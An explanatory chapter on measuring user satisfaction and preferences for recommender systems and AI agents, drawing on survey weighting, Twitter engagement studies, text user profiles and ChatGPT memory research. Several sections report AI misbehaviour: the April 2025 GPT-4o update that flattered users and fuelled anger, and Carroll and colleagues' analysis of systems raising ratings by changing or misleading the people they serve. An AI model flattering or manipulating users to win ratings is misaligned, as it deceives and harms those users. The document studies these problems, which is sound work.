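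*Non-response bias* is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from people who don't. If a share $r$ of users respond, with an average answer of $\mu_r$, and the rest would have averaged $\mu_n$, then the true average differs from the survey's by

$$(1-r)(\mu_n - \mu_r)$$

*Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) describes a product survey with a response rate of about 0.6%. At that rate $1-r$ is 0.994, so the error is almost the entire difference between respondents' and nonrespondents' average ratings. If respondents averaged 4.2 out of 5 and everyone else would have averaged 3.6, the survey overstates satisfaction by about 0.6. Sending out ten times as many surveys would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error.

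TikTok corrects for this with a second model, which predicts how likely each user is to answer. An answer from someone with a 2% chance of responding then counts as 50 answers, and one from someone with a 20% chance counts as five. Suppose the app surveys 500 keen users and 500 reluctant ones (the numbers are invented):

| | Keen users | Reluctant users | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who answer | 20% | 2% | 11% |
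| Answers | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| "I like it" | 80 | 4 | 84 |
| Like rate without weights | 80% | 40% | 76% |
| Like rate with weights | 80% | 40% | 60% |

The weighted figure is right if the ten reluctant users who answered resemble the 490 who didn't. If the unhappiest ones closed the app before the survey appeared, weighting can't recover their opinions. Weighting also makes the result depend heavily on a few people. If one more of those ten had answered "I like it", the overall figure would be five points higher.

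According to Yu and colleagues, users reported 1.75% fewer videos and disliked 2.57% fewer after TikTok launched the system. These gains are modest and come from the company's own figures, which don't show how much the weighting contributed.

### Asking Twitter's users what they wanted to see

A platform can check its engagement scores by asking people about the posts those scores selected. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this from outside Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, when they ran the study, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying or lingering for two minutes. They recruited 806 users in the US, some of whom took part up to four times.

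Milli and colleagues used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each participant. The extension hid the page so that participants didn't see these tweets beforehand. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then went through both sets in a random order. For each tweet, they reported the emotions it expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it ("yes", "indifferent" or "no"). On average, only 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both sets.

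The table compares Twitter's ranking with the chronological one. The unit is the standard deviation of the answers for the chronological tweets, which measures how much those answers vary.

| | Difference under Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger in the tweet, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
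| Reader's feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the site, but the extra time overstated their satisfaction. Users liked the ranking's selection only slightly better overall than the tweets they would have seen in date order, and they liked its political tweets less. Engagement was therefore some guide to what people wanted, but a bad one for the tweets most likely to make them angry.

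Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by stated preference, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 that person had judged. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and happier than the ones Twitter had picked. However, partisanship fell almost entirely because the ranking removed tweets by the reader's political opponents, and readers saw less hostility towards their own side but about as much towards the other. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostile content fell sharply and readers did not see more from their own side.

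This part of the study was exploratory, with only 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them already picked for engagement. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The results still suggest that a builder who asks people what they want would get less of the outrage that people click on and regret, but possibly more of the one-sidedness that they want.

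The researchers also had GPT-4 judge the tweets, and its judgements of how angry or partisan they were led to much the same results as the readers' judgements. They didn't use it to judge how readers felt or what readers wanted to see. Developers who use a language model to score satisfaction should likewise separate what the text shows from how the user felt. The model can probably tell whether an answer was rude or a user complained, but judging whether a silent user was content takes much more guesswork.

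Different kinds of engagement can also lead to opposite conclusions about what users value. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values expressed in posts, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values that 715 American users of X said they held. On a scale of agreement from −1 to 1, posts from accounts that people followed agreed with their values (0.30), but the posts that X's algorithm promoted tended to go against them (−0.15).

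Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well. Replies did not, and Democrats were even slightly more likely to reply to posts that went against their values (−0.07), presumably because people reply to things they object to. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. At that weight, a 2% chance of a reply counts for more than a 50% chance of a like. If users argue with posts they dislike and X then shows them more of these posts, their feeds could move steadily further from what they value. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation causally, and their data on individual engagement come from only 149 people. When they repeated the study, the promoted posts slightly agreed with Republicans' values and still went against Democrats'.

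### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings are more deliberate than clicks, but they can go wrong too. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*, meaning it aimed to please users at the expense of honesty. It flattered them, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained what had happened in a short post on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

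OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write responses, scoring the responses with several *reward signals* and making high-scoring responses more likely. These signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give in ChatGPT, and also changed how the model used memory and more recent data.

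Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, and it released the model because the users had responded well. By Sunday 27 April it had changed its mind. It adjusted the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

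The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, by which of two answers people prefer, and by how much they use the product. If people give flattery a thumbs up, a model trained on those ratings will flatter them, and a trial that counts the same ratings will show an improvement.

OpenAI added the signal, released a sycophantic model and withdrew it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, written by outsiders, also describes the update as sycophantic. The cause of the sycophancy is less certain. In the longer post, OpenAI offers an "early assessment" that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem in combination. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI does not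 report in either post that it trained the same model without the thumbs signal, which would be the obvious way to find out. It also says in the short post that it already used thumbs data in training, so it is unclear how different the new signal was.

OpenAI's explanation is at least plausible, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9.

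| Weight on thumbs | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

A new signal with a weight of 20% does no visible harm. But if a second change with the same bias takes another 20% of the weight, the flattering answer scores highest. A developer who tests each change on its own would approve both.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy to its tests before each launch, to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the user trial looks good, and to give more weight to its testers' impressions. It also planned to let some users try new models early and to announce even small updates. In the short post, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Giving it more weight would help if users tire of flattery, but not if they come to depend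 on it.

### Raising the score by changing the person

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Kanwal and Tran draw on, explains why satisfaction over a longer period can still be the wrong thing to maximise. In its example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant's developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health raises that satisfaction more than constantly reminding her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food and feeling fine about it. The satisfaction score is accurate, because she is content, but the assistant raised it by changing how she feels about her diet.

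In formal terms, a system that adds up satisfaction as it goes maximises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $a_t$ is the system's action at step $t$, which takes the world from situation $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, and $H$ is the number of steps it plans for. The function $R$ gives the person's rating, and $\theta_t$ stands for everything about them that affects it at that moment, including their preferences, beliefs and mood. The system's actions can change $\theta$, so it can earn a higher total by turning the person into someone who gives higher ratings.

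In another of their examples, a man called Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would love them if he became a believer. Showing him the first one lowers the system's score by 100 points, because Bob hates it. It also converts him, so each further one adds 100. If leaving Bob alone scores zero, the system's total is back to zero after two steps and positive after three. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases in which the person can change once and can't change back. If the changed person would give higher ratings on average than the original person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will always score highest by changing them.

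Planning less far ahead would protect Bob, since a system that plans only one step ahead counts only the loss. But it would encourage clickbait, which gets a good response today and loses the user's trust later. Only a system that plans further ahead has an incentive to avoid clickbait, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons.

Asking people only at the end doesn't help either, because by then Bob has become a believer. Holding the system to a person's original preferences also has a drawback. If a therapy chatbot learns what a client likes to hear while the client still believes in unhealthy habits of thought, it will keep encouraging those habits after the client might have begun to doubt them.

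A system can also raise the rating without changing what the person wants, by leading them to misjudge whether they got it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that sycophancy can be understood this way. Raters judge a chatbot's answer after reading it, so training can reward flattery, a confident tone or leaving out inconvenient facts.

All of these cases are constructed to show what an optimal system would do, and real systems may fall well short of that. The GPT-4o episode is good evidence that a deployed chatbot can please its users in ways its developer considers harmful. It doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed, and the update was withdrawn within days. Evidence from social media is mixed. Milli and colleagues note that experiments on Facebook and Instagram lasting up to three months found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on how people felt about their political opponents.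 I would expect inflated ratings, but test for changed preferences rather than assume them.

To test whether training an agent on satisfaction scores changes what users want, a company needs to know how their wants would have changed anyway. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with a system that does nothing. A company can approximate that comparison by giving some randomly chosen users a version that it hasn't trained on satisfaction scores. It would ask both groups what they want at the start and again three months later. If users of the trained dinner agent have stopped caring about vegetables and the others haven't, the training has probably changed what people want. The users' original answers can then help settle whether the change is welcome.

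### Asking again later

An easier check is to compare the ratings people give immediately with those they give after experiencing the result. A traveller who is delighted with the price of a $300 flight when they book it may feel differently after seven hours in an airport. The builder should ask one random group immediately and another later, because someone who has already given five stars may feel bound to repeat that rating.

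Ratings may fall over time no matter what the agent does, so the comparison needs at least two agents. Suppose 100 people answer in each of the four groups below (the ratings are invented).

| | Rated at once | Rated a month later | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4.6 | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| Agent B | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.1 |

The builder would release A based on immediate ratings, but B based on delayed ratings. A's average rating fell by 0.6 more than B's. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 1, this difference has a standard error of $\sqrt{4/100} = 0.2$, so it is unlikely to be chance. The right delay depends on the task. A month is enough for a dinner or a flight but not for career advice. The 2025 article on news recommendation found little or no published research on how users' experience of recommender systems develops over time, so a builder will probably have to try several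 delays.

Averages can hide the most useful cases. To find them, the builder should remind people of particular decisions the agent made and what happened, then ask whether they would want it to do the same again. Each decision then falls into one of four groups.

| | Glad of it later | Regretted it later |
|---|---|---|
| Rated well at the time | The agent served the user | Flattery, temptation or a hidden cost |
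| Rated badly at the time | Unwelcome advice that helped | An ordinary failure |

Training on immediate ratings pushes an agent towards everything in the top row, including responses that people later regret. It also pushes the agent away from unwelcome advice that helped, such as telling a user not to send an angry email to their boss. The builder should read the conversations in both groups, and keep users' later feedback out of training so that it remains an independent check.

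Users can also be wrong about whether they regret a result, so where possible the builder should compare their answers with facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. If a user says a month later that they're glad of the agent's bug fix, but they have had to repair the same bug three more times, the repairs are better evidence than the rating.

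## Showing people the model in a form they can judge

A traveller who regrets a seven-hour layover can give the booking one star, but the builder can't tell from the rating which of the agent's assumptions about the traveller led to that booking. The traveller could often point out the wrong assumption if they saw the agent's model, though whether they notice it depends on how the builder displays the model.

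### Five ways to show the same model

Take the utility function from the fares example, with its weights of −1 for every $100 of fare and −0.3 for every hour of layover. The builder could show it to the traveller in any of these forms (the wording is invented):

| Form | What the traveller sees | What they can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | "Price −1.0, layover −0.3" | Whether each thing counts for or against a flight | How much each matters in practice |
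| Trade-off | "You would pay $30 to avoid an hour's layover" | Whether the amount sounds right | Whether it holds for an overnight wait |
| Sample decisions | "I would book the $420 flight, not the $300 one" | Whether they would choose the same | The reason, and every decision not shown |
| Text profile | "Dislikes long layovers but watches costs" | Whether the description is true | How the agent weighs one phrase against the other |
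| Attributes read from a neural network | "Income: high (78%)" | Whether the guess is true | What the agent does with it |

Raw weights can mislead people even when they are correct. A traveller who sees 1.0 for price and 0.3 for layovers may conclude that price matters about three times as much in the agent's choices. If the fare were counted in single dollars instead of hundreds, the weights would be 0.01 and 0.3, and layovers would seem 30 times as important as price, though the agent would book the same flights. Dividing the layover weight by the price weight gives $30 an hour in both cases, which the traveller can compare with what they have paid before. But that figure doesn't show them that the model puts the same value on avoiding the first hour of a layover, which they may need for changing planes, as on avoiding the seventh.

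Sample decisions work for any model, including a neural network that nobody can read, because the builder needs only the model's output. But very different models can lead to the same decision. An agent that picks the $420 flight, which saves six hours, might value an hour at $21 or at $100. The builder can narrow the range by choosing samples close to the point where the agent's choice flips. An agent that values an hour at $30 would pay an extra $160 to save six hours, but not an extra $200. If the traveller would refuse the first or accept the second, the model is wrong.

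For a model with two or three features, I would show the trade-off with a pair of decisions like these. But a film service may track hundreds of features, and nobody would read hundreds of trade-offs. Some researchers use text instead.

### Describing a person in a paragraph

Most recommender systems represent a user by an embedding. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) proposes replacing the embedding with a text short enough for the user to read and edit. The system first writes a summary of limited length from the user's ratings or behaviour, then recommends items using only that summary. A longer summary could hold more detail but would take more effort to check.

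In one made-up example, Radlinski and colleagues describe a film fan who likes *Star Trek* and *The Shawshank Redemption* and dislikes *The Hangover*, *Saving Private Ryan* and *Memento*. The system writes that this person doesn't like romantic comedies, films about World War II or complicated films. The fan replies that they dislike films about drunken behaviour but enjoy more refined romantic comedies, and the system then recommends *Roman Holiday*. The fan could not have found the mistake about romantic comedies by looking at an embedding. The researchers supported the idea of showing users a written profile with a qualitative feasibility study.

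Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*, built a system of this kind from reviews of films on Amazon and hotels on TripAdvisor. It works as follows:

1. Software picks out one feature from each review, such as "pool" in "the swimming pool is fantastic", and converts the reviewer's star rating to a scale from −1 to 1.
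2. A formula scores how much each feature seems to matter to the reviewer, and the system keeps the top five.
3. A language model reads up to five reviews for each of these features and summarises them in a short profile.
4. A second, smaller language model reads the profile and the name of a film or hotel, and predicts how many stars the person would give it.

The formula in the second step is

$$U(f) = |\bar r_f| \times \frac{n_f}{n} \times \min\left(2,\ \frac{|\bar r_f|}{\sigma_f/\sqrt{n_f}}\right)$$

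where $\bar r_f$ is the average rating in the $n_f$ reviews that mention feature $f$, $n$ is the person's total number of reviews, and $\sigma_f$ is how much the ratings vary. The last factor lowers the score of features on which the person's opinion is unclear.

Suppose someone has written 20 hotel reviews. Eight mention the pool, with an average rating of 0.5, and two mention breakfast, with an average of −0.75. If the ratings are consistent enough for the last factor to reach its maximum of 2, the pool scores $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 2 = 0.4$ and breakfast scores $0.75 \times 0.1 \times 2 = 0.15$. The reviewer feels more strongly about breakfast, but the pool ranks higher because it comes up more often. A need mentioned only once, such as step-free access, could easily miss the top five. The user may not notice, because omissions from a profile are harder to spot than errors.

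The profile also depends on which language model writes it. In *SciNUP*, Arustashvili and Balog (2025) generated profiles of 1,000 researchers from their papers, half with GPT-4o and half with Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4o tended to describe the researchers' interests as either narrow or broad, while Llama more often described them as somewhere in between.

### What readable text costs in accuracy

Ramos and colleagues' predictions were about as accurate as those of systems that use embeddings. For films, the text-based system's predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.68 stars, compared with 0.69 for matrix factorisation, a standard method that uses embeddings. For hotels, the text-based system was off by 0.61 or 0.62 stars, depending on which model wrote the profiles, compared with 0.60. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*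 and got nearly the same results.

These tests covered only films and hotels that users had already picked and reviewed, but a recommender has to find things they haven't seen. Mamie and van den Bergh therefore took 200 users and, for each, mixed one film the user had liked with 99 the user had never reviewed. They then measured how highly each system ranked the liked film. Random ranking would put it at the 50th percentile on average.

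| System | Average percentile of the liked film |
|---|---|
| Text profile and film descriptions | 51 |
| Text profile and film titles | 54 |
| Matrix factorisation that predicts ratings | 55 |
| The same films for everyone, most popular first | 70 |
| Matrix factorisation that ranks films | 81 |

The text-based system did worse than recommending popular films to everyone. Mamie and van den Bergh blame the way Ramos and colleagues trained it to predict ratings, because an embedding-based system trained for the same task did almost as badly. Every training example was a film that the person had chosen to watch, so the system never saw a film that didn't suit them. It could predict ratings well by learning which people rate generously and which films get high ratings.

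*Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (Öncel, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes CCBR, a system that learns to rank items from a whole catalogue. One language model writes a description of each item from its picture, trailer or sound, without being given its title, and another combines the descriptions of a user's past items into a profile. A text encoder, a neural network that turns text into numbers, then converts the profile into a form that an ordinary recommender can use to score items. The researchers trained the encoder to produce numbers similar to those the recommender would have learned from the user's history.

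Öncel and colleagues tested seven recommenders, with and without text profiles, on users who were not in the training data. The table compares the best result with profiles to the best without them. The scores are NDCG, which rises towards 1 as the items a person chose move up the list.

| | Without profiles | With profiles | With profiles and a stronger text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.515 | 0.496 | 0.501 |
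| Clothes | 0.270 | 0.222 | 0.250 |
| Music | 0.462 | 0.338 | 0.383 |

Readable profiles lowered the best score by about 4% for films, 18% for clothes and 27% for music. Öncel and colleagues say that their system "does not significantly deteriorate" performance, which seems fair for films but generous for music. The stronger encoder reduced the losses to about 3%, 7% and 17%, so part of the original loss came from the first encoder failing to use information that was in the text. Films may have lost the least because a taste in films is easier to put into words. Catalogue size can't fully explain why music did worst, because there were nearly six times as many films as clothes and films still lost less.

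### What ChatGPT writes about its users

A chatbot's memory is the text profile that most people are likely to have, and in 2026 two groups of researchers examined ChatGPT's memories of its users. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 people, mostly in Europe and the US, who requested their ChatGPT records under European data protection law and then donated them. ChatGPT had stored 2,050 memories about 65 of them. For 96% of these memories, the researchers found no request to remember anything in the message that led to the entry. They searched for phrases such as "remember" and "note that", so they may have missed requests worded differently.

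In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) studied 7,051 memory updates from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They also searched for typical phrases in several languages, allowing for typing errors, and classified 95% of the updates as automatic. The close agreement between studies of such different users makes the finding more credible, though both relied on similar searches. ChatGPT lets users review and delete their memories, but people who never asked it to remember anything have little reason to look.

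Dash and colleagues found psychological information in 52% of the entries. This category includes preferences and goals, which an agent needs to know, and 73% of the psychological entries contained a desire of this kind. Some entries are intimate, such as one about a user's fear of failure when making major career decisions. The researchers also found sensitive data, such as health information, in 7% of all entries, although OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information proactively. The 7% is a rough figure, because GPT-4o classified the entries and agreed with human annotators on personal data only 74% of the time.

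Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of the memories are grounded in what users had said. This figure is the average share of an entry's words that also appear in the user's messages or in earlier memories. The share was 47% when the researchers compared each entry only with the message that led to it. Matching words don't guarantee the same meaning, and a false memory can count as support for a later one. GPT-4o's ratings of the content are more informative: 77% of the entries were stated or paraphrased from the user's history, 14% were logical inferences, and 9% were weakly supported or unsupported. Some of that 9% may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see. Others were guesses, as when a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana."

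An entry can also be true when ChatGPT writes it but misleading a month later. Zaman and Hoque argue that memory turns passing complaints into permanent traits, and they give examples such as a user who "experiences a persistent dry cough". Their figures suggest that this is not the usual pattern, since symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4% of those in memory. A date beside each entry would help users spot the ones that no longer apply.

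Both studies cover ChatGPT's older memory system. OpenAI has since introduced a background process it calls "dreaming", which builds the memory from many conversations. If an entry draws on dozens of chats, a user may find it harder to work out where a mistake came from.

### Showing how sure the system is

Without a confidence score, "User likes Nirvana" looks just as certain as the user's name. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a system that observes what a person does on their computer and infers statements about them, which the paper calls *propositions*. The system stores propositions separately from its observations and gives each one a confidence from 0 to 1. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the proposition that a friend has invited the user to a wedding gets 1.0. The proposition that the user needs to buy or rent a suit gets 0.4, because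 the user never said so.

This helps the user decide what to check first if the confidences are *calibrated*, meaning they match how often the statements are true. Of 100 statements with a confidence of 0.4, about 40 should be true. If only 10 are, an agent that relies on these numbers will act on guesses it should have asked about. The user can judge whether the statement about the suit is true, but a builder needs many such judgements to tell whether 0.4 was the right confidence.

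The agent's confidence in a statement also doesn't measure how much it matters to the user. An agent might be certain that someone dislikes layovers without knowing whether they would pay $5 or $50 to avoid one. A useful display would give both confidence and importance, for example "We are fairly sure that you would pay between $20 and $40 to avoid an hour's wait."

### Reading a language model's internal states

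A chatbot may answer differently because it assumes the user is a man or a teenager, without stating that assumption anywhere the user can read it. Researchers can sometimes detect such assumptions with a *probe*, a small program that learns to predict an attribute of the user from the numbers inside a neural network as the network processes a conversation.

*TalkTuner*, an early prototype from *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), displays guesses of this kind beside the chat. Every attribute starts as "unknown". As the conversation goes on, the dashboard shows the chatbot's current guess about demographic attributes such as gender, with a confidence from 0% to 100%. The user can change a guess by clicking an arrow. Clicking the one beside "male", for example, makes the chatbot treat the user as male with 100% confidence and marks the attribute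 as "Pinned". A user who suspects that the chatbot gives women different career advice can ask the same question with gender set to male and then to female.

The dashboard normally shows only the most likely value for each attribute, to avoid overwhelming people. It can't reveal an assumption that nobody has built a probe for. Demographic attributes are also very different from preferences, so a user may confirm that the chatbot has their gender right and still not know what holiday preferences it has inferred.

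### Does the display match what drives decisions?

Any of these displays can describe the person accurately but misrepresent how the agent makes decisions. A display is *faithful* if the agent's decisions depend on what it shows, in the way it suggests. Suppose a film service writes an accurate summary of a subscriber's taste but still uses an embedding to choose films. The subscriber could approve or rewrite every sentence without changing any recommendations.

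Radlinski and colleagues tried to rule this out by having the system recommend from the text alone. Ramos and colleagues built their system that way and reported that editing the profiles gave users more control. Mamie and van den Bergh tested that claim by replacing a profile about romantic comedies with one about crime and mystery thrillers, then having the system rate 330 films, 110 each from romance, action and crime. Predicted ratings rose by 0.09 stars for crime films and 0.06 for romance films, a difference no larger than chance could explain. Crime films' share of the top 50 rose from 28% to 30%. Editing the profile mainly changed how generously the system predicted the person would rate films.

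They also altered the numbers inside the neural network directly. A probe's estimate of the probability that the profile described a crime fan rose from 6% to almost 100%, yet crime films moved on average by no more than 0.2 places in the ranking of 330. Part of that rise was inevitable, because the researchers altered the same numbers that the probe relies on. But users of a dashboard based on this probe would have read that the system now classed them as crime fans, while its recommendations stayed much the same. Mamie and van den Bergh still conclude that the profiles let users steer the system's predictions, but their own experiment contradicts this.

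Editing profiles did change the recommendations in CCBR. Öncel and colleagues had a language model add one genre to a profile or remove one, and compared the genre's share of the top 20 recommendations before and after. Removing a genre clearly reduced its share, while adding one had a large effect for some genres and a small one for others. Drama's share was hard to change in either direction because about half the films in the catalogue are labelled as dramas.

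CCBR also shows that a system can respond wrongly to a plain sentence. When the researchers changed "enjoys" to "dislikes" for horror or another genre, the genre's share fell consistently only in a version trained on profiles that included dislikes. The standard version was trained on profiles that listed only likes. A user who writes "no horror" in such a system has no way of knowing that the request may not reduce horror's share.

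People can't judge faithfulness by reading the profile closely. Arustashvili and Balog cite a study of music listeners in which there was only a weak correlation between how well a profile seemed to represent someone and how well it worked for recommending music. The builder has to test it, which they can do by changing one line:

1. Choose a line and write down which decisions it should affect. If "would pay $30 to avoid an hour's layover" becomes $10, the agent should switch to the cheaper fare whenever the shorter layover costs between $10 and $30 for each hour saved. Its other choices should stay the same.
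2. Collect decisions of both kinds.
3. Run the agent twice with the original profile, to see how often its choices change for no reason.
4. Edit the line, leave everything else alone and run the agent again.

Here are some invented results for three agents, each of which made 100 choices.

| | Changes among the 40 choices the edit should affect | Changes among the 60 it should not |
|---|---|---|
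| Each agent, original profile run twice | 2 | 3 |
| Agent A after the edit | 36 | 4 |
| Agent B after the edit | 3 | 3 |
| Agent C after the edit | 35 | 31 |

Agent A uses the line as written, and Agent B ignores it. Agent C reads too much into it, perhaps by assuming that anyone who values an hour at $10 must be short of money and always wants the cheapest airline. A builder who looked only at the first column would think A and C were equally faithful. The second column is just as necessary in practice. In Mamie and van den Bergh's experiment, the new profile raised predicted ratings by far more than chance would explain, and only the comparison between genres showed that the edit hadn't had its stated effect.

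The test can miss a line that matters if another line covers much the same preference. If the profile also contains "hates waiting in airports", the agent may keep avoiding layovers after the edit, so the builder should change both lines together. The test also can't detect whether the agent is using information from outside the profile. To check, the builder can delete the whole profile and see whether the agent still predicts this traveller's choices better than a stranger's. If it does, it is using something the traveller can't see, such as old conversations.

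Users can run a small version of the test themselves if the product supports it. Before the traveller saves a change from $30 to $10, the agent could show how it would make three upcoming bookings under the old line and under the new one.

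## Making a person's corrections take effect

Suppose the traveller opens the agent's profile and changes "would pay $30 to avoid an hour's layover" to $10. The new figure must pass through four stages before it affects a booking. It can fail at any of them, and the traveller can't tell which from the ticket alone.

| Stage | What should happen | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The system stores $10 | The profile still says $30 when the traveller reopens it |
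| Precedence | The $10 survives the next automatic update | The $30 comes back a week later |
| Reach | Every component that uses the profile reads the new figure | The flight search changes but the fare alerts don't |
| Result | The agent books different flights | The profile says $10 and the bookings stay the same |

### YouTube's buttons in 2022

People could object to recommendations long before they could read a profile of themselves. YouTube lets viewers press "Dislike", "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel", or remove a video from their watch history. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested whether these controls work. Its study, *Does This Button Work?*, used data from 22,722 volunteers.

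The volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos. Mozilla randomly assigned them to groups. In four groups the button sent YouTube one of the four signals, and in a fifth it sent nothing, which showed how many similar videos people would have received anyway. Research assistants then compared about 40,000 pairs of videos, each with a rejected video and one that YouTube recommended afterwards, and judged whether the two were too similar.

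Mozilla found that YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" button prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations. Removing a video from the history prevented 29%, "Dislike" prevented 12%, and "Not interested" prevented 11%. After one user removed a video called "A Grandma Ate Cookie Dough For Lunch Every Week" from their history, YouTube later recommended a similar video about something a dad ate.

Even "Don't recommend channel", the plainest instruction, didn't always work. According to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, the chapter on the experiment, 0.4% of later recommendations came from the rejected video's channel when the button did nothing, and 0.1% still did after that instruction. The controls also had less effect on the sidebar than on the homepage. Mozilla suggests that YouTube gives feedback less weight in the sidebar because it already knows what the person is watching.

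Mozilla decided which videos counted as too similar, and a volunteer who rejected one horror video may have been happy to see others. YouTube may also have changed its system since. But the comparison between the groups is fair, and it shows that the controls had a small effect, although many of the people Mozilla surveyed felt they had none.

The effort required to give feedback also matters. Volunteers with the one-click button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos, compared with 37 for those who had only YouTube's own menus. The difference was statistically significant only when Mozilla excluded the heaviest users of the controls.

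### One correction inside Instagram

*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) later described what happens to a correction inside Meta's products. The system it presents runs on Instagram and Facebook and supplies the list of interests that Instagram users see under "Your Algorithm". The researchers all work at Meta, and nobody outside the company can rerun their experiments.

In their example, a user removes Reality TV from the list and adds Painting. The system handles it like this:

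1. Before the edit, a language model has read the user's recent activity and proposed some interests. The system has searched the user's history for activity that supports each one, dropped those with fewer than three supporting events, and displayed a ranked selection of the rest.
2. When the user makes the edit, the system converts the wording into a standard form and runs the same content checks that it applies to its own inferences. If it rejects the entry, the user sees an error message.
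3. It stores the edit separately from the inferred interests. An inferred interest can expire as the evidence for it fades, but the edit stays until the user changes it. If the user keeps watching reality shows, the model may infer the interest again, but the removal outranks the inference.
4. Four search methods look for painting videos and add them to those the recommender would have considered anyway. The ranking stage gives them a temporary boost, and Instagram can reserve a few of the top positions for them.
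5. A counter tracks how many painting videos the user has seen recently, whichever part of the recommender found them. When the count is high the system holds back, and when it fades the system looks for more.

A system should accept an interest that the user adds even if nothing in the user's history supports it. Someone who wants to take up painting may never have watched a video about it, so a system that required such evidence would reject the corrections it could not have predicted from its data.

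Users accepted about 88.5% of the interests on the list, based on 7,261 ratings from 393 people. On average, each person rated about 18 interests and rejected about two. Of the rejected interests, 41% reflected content people had viewed without being interested in it, 29% reflected passing interests, and 21% reflected no personal interest. More viewing data won't remove the first kind of error, because the users did watch those videos and only they can say that they weren't interested.

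The 88.5% figure doesn't measure how many interests are missing from the list, and the rule about supporting events makes the list shorter. Guo and colleagues compared profiles with a reference list written by a language model. Requiring three supporting events raised the share of profile interests that matched the reference from 69.9% to 77.4%, but lowered the share of the reference that the profiles covered from 46.2% to 28.7%. Users reviewing such a list should spend as much time on what to add as on what to delete.

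### How much the edit changes

During a week of ordinary use, the average user received a matching video for 79.6% of their new interests on the day they added them. This figure covers users who went on to watch more than ten videos that day. The measure is lenient because one matching video was enough to count, and some of these users would have come across one anyway.

To find out how many, Guo and colleagues ran an *ablation*, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what they contribute. They randomly assigned users to five versions, each missing one more layer than the one before.

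| Removed at this step | Fall in same-day matches |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the normal system) | |
| Ranking boosts | 8.7 points |
| Reserved top positions | 11.1 points |
| Filters for unwanted topics | No measurable change |
| Searches for matching videos | 13.7 points |

The three layers that deliver new interests together add 33.5 points. Subtracting that from the normal system's 79.6% leaves about 46%, so perhaps half of the matches would have turned up without any of these layers. This estimate is rough because the 79.6% comes from a slightly broader count of matches than the experiment used.

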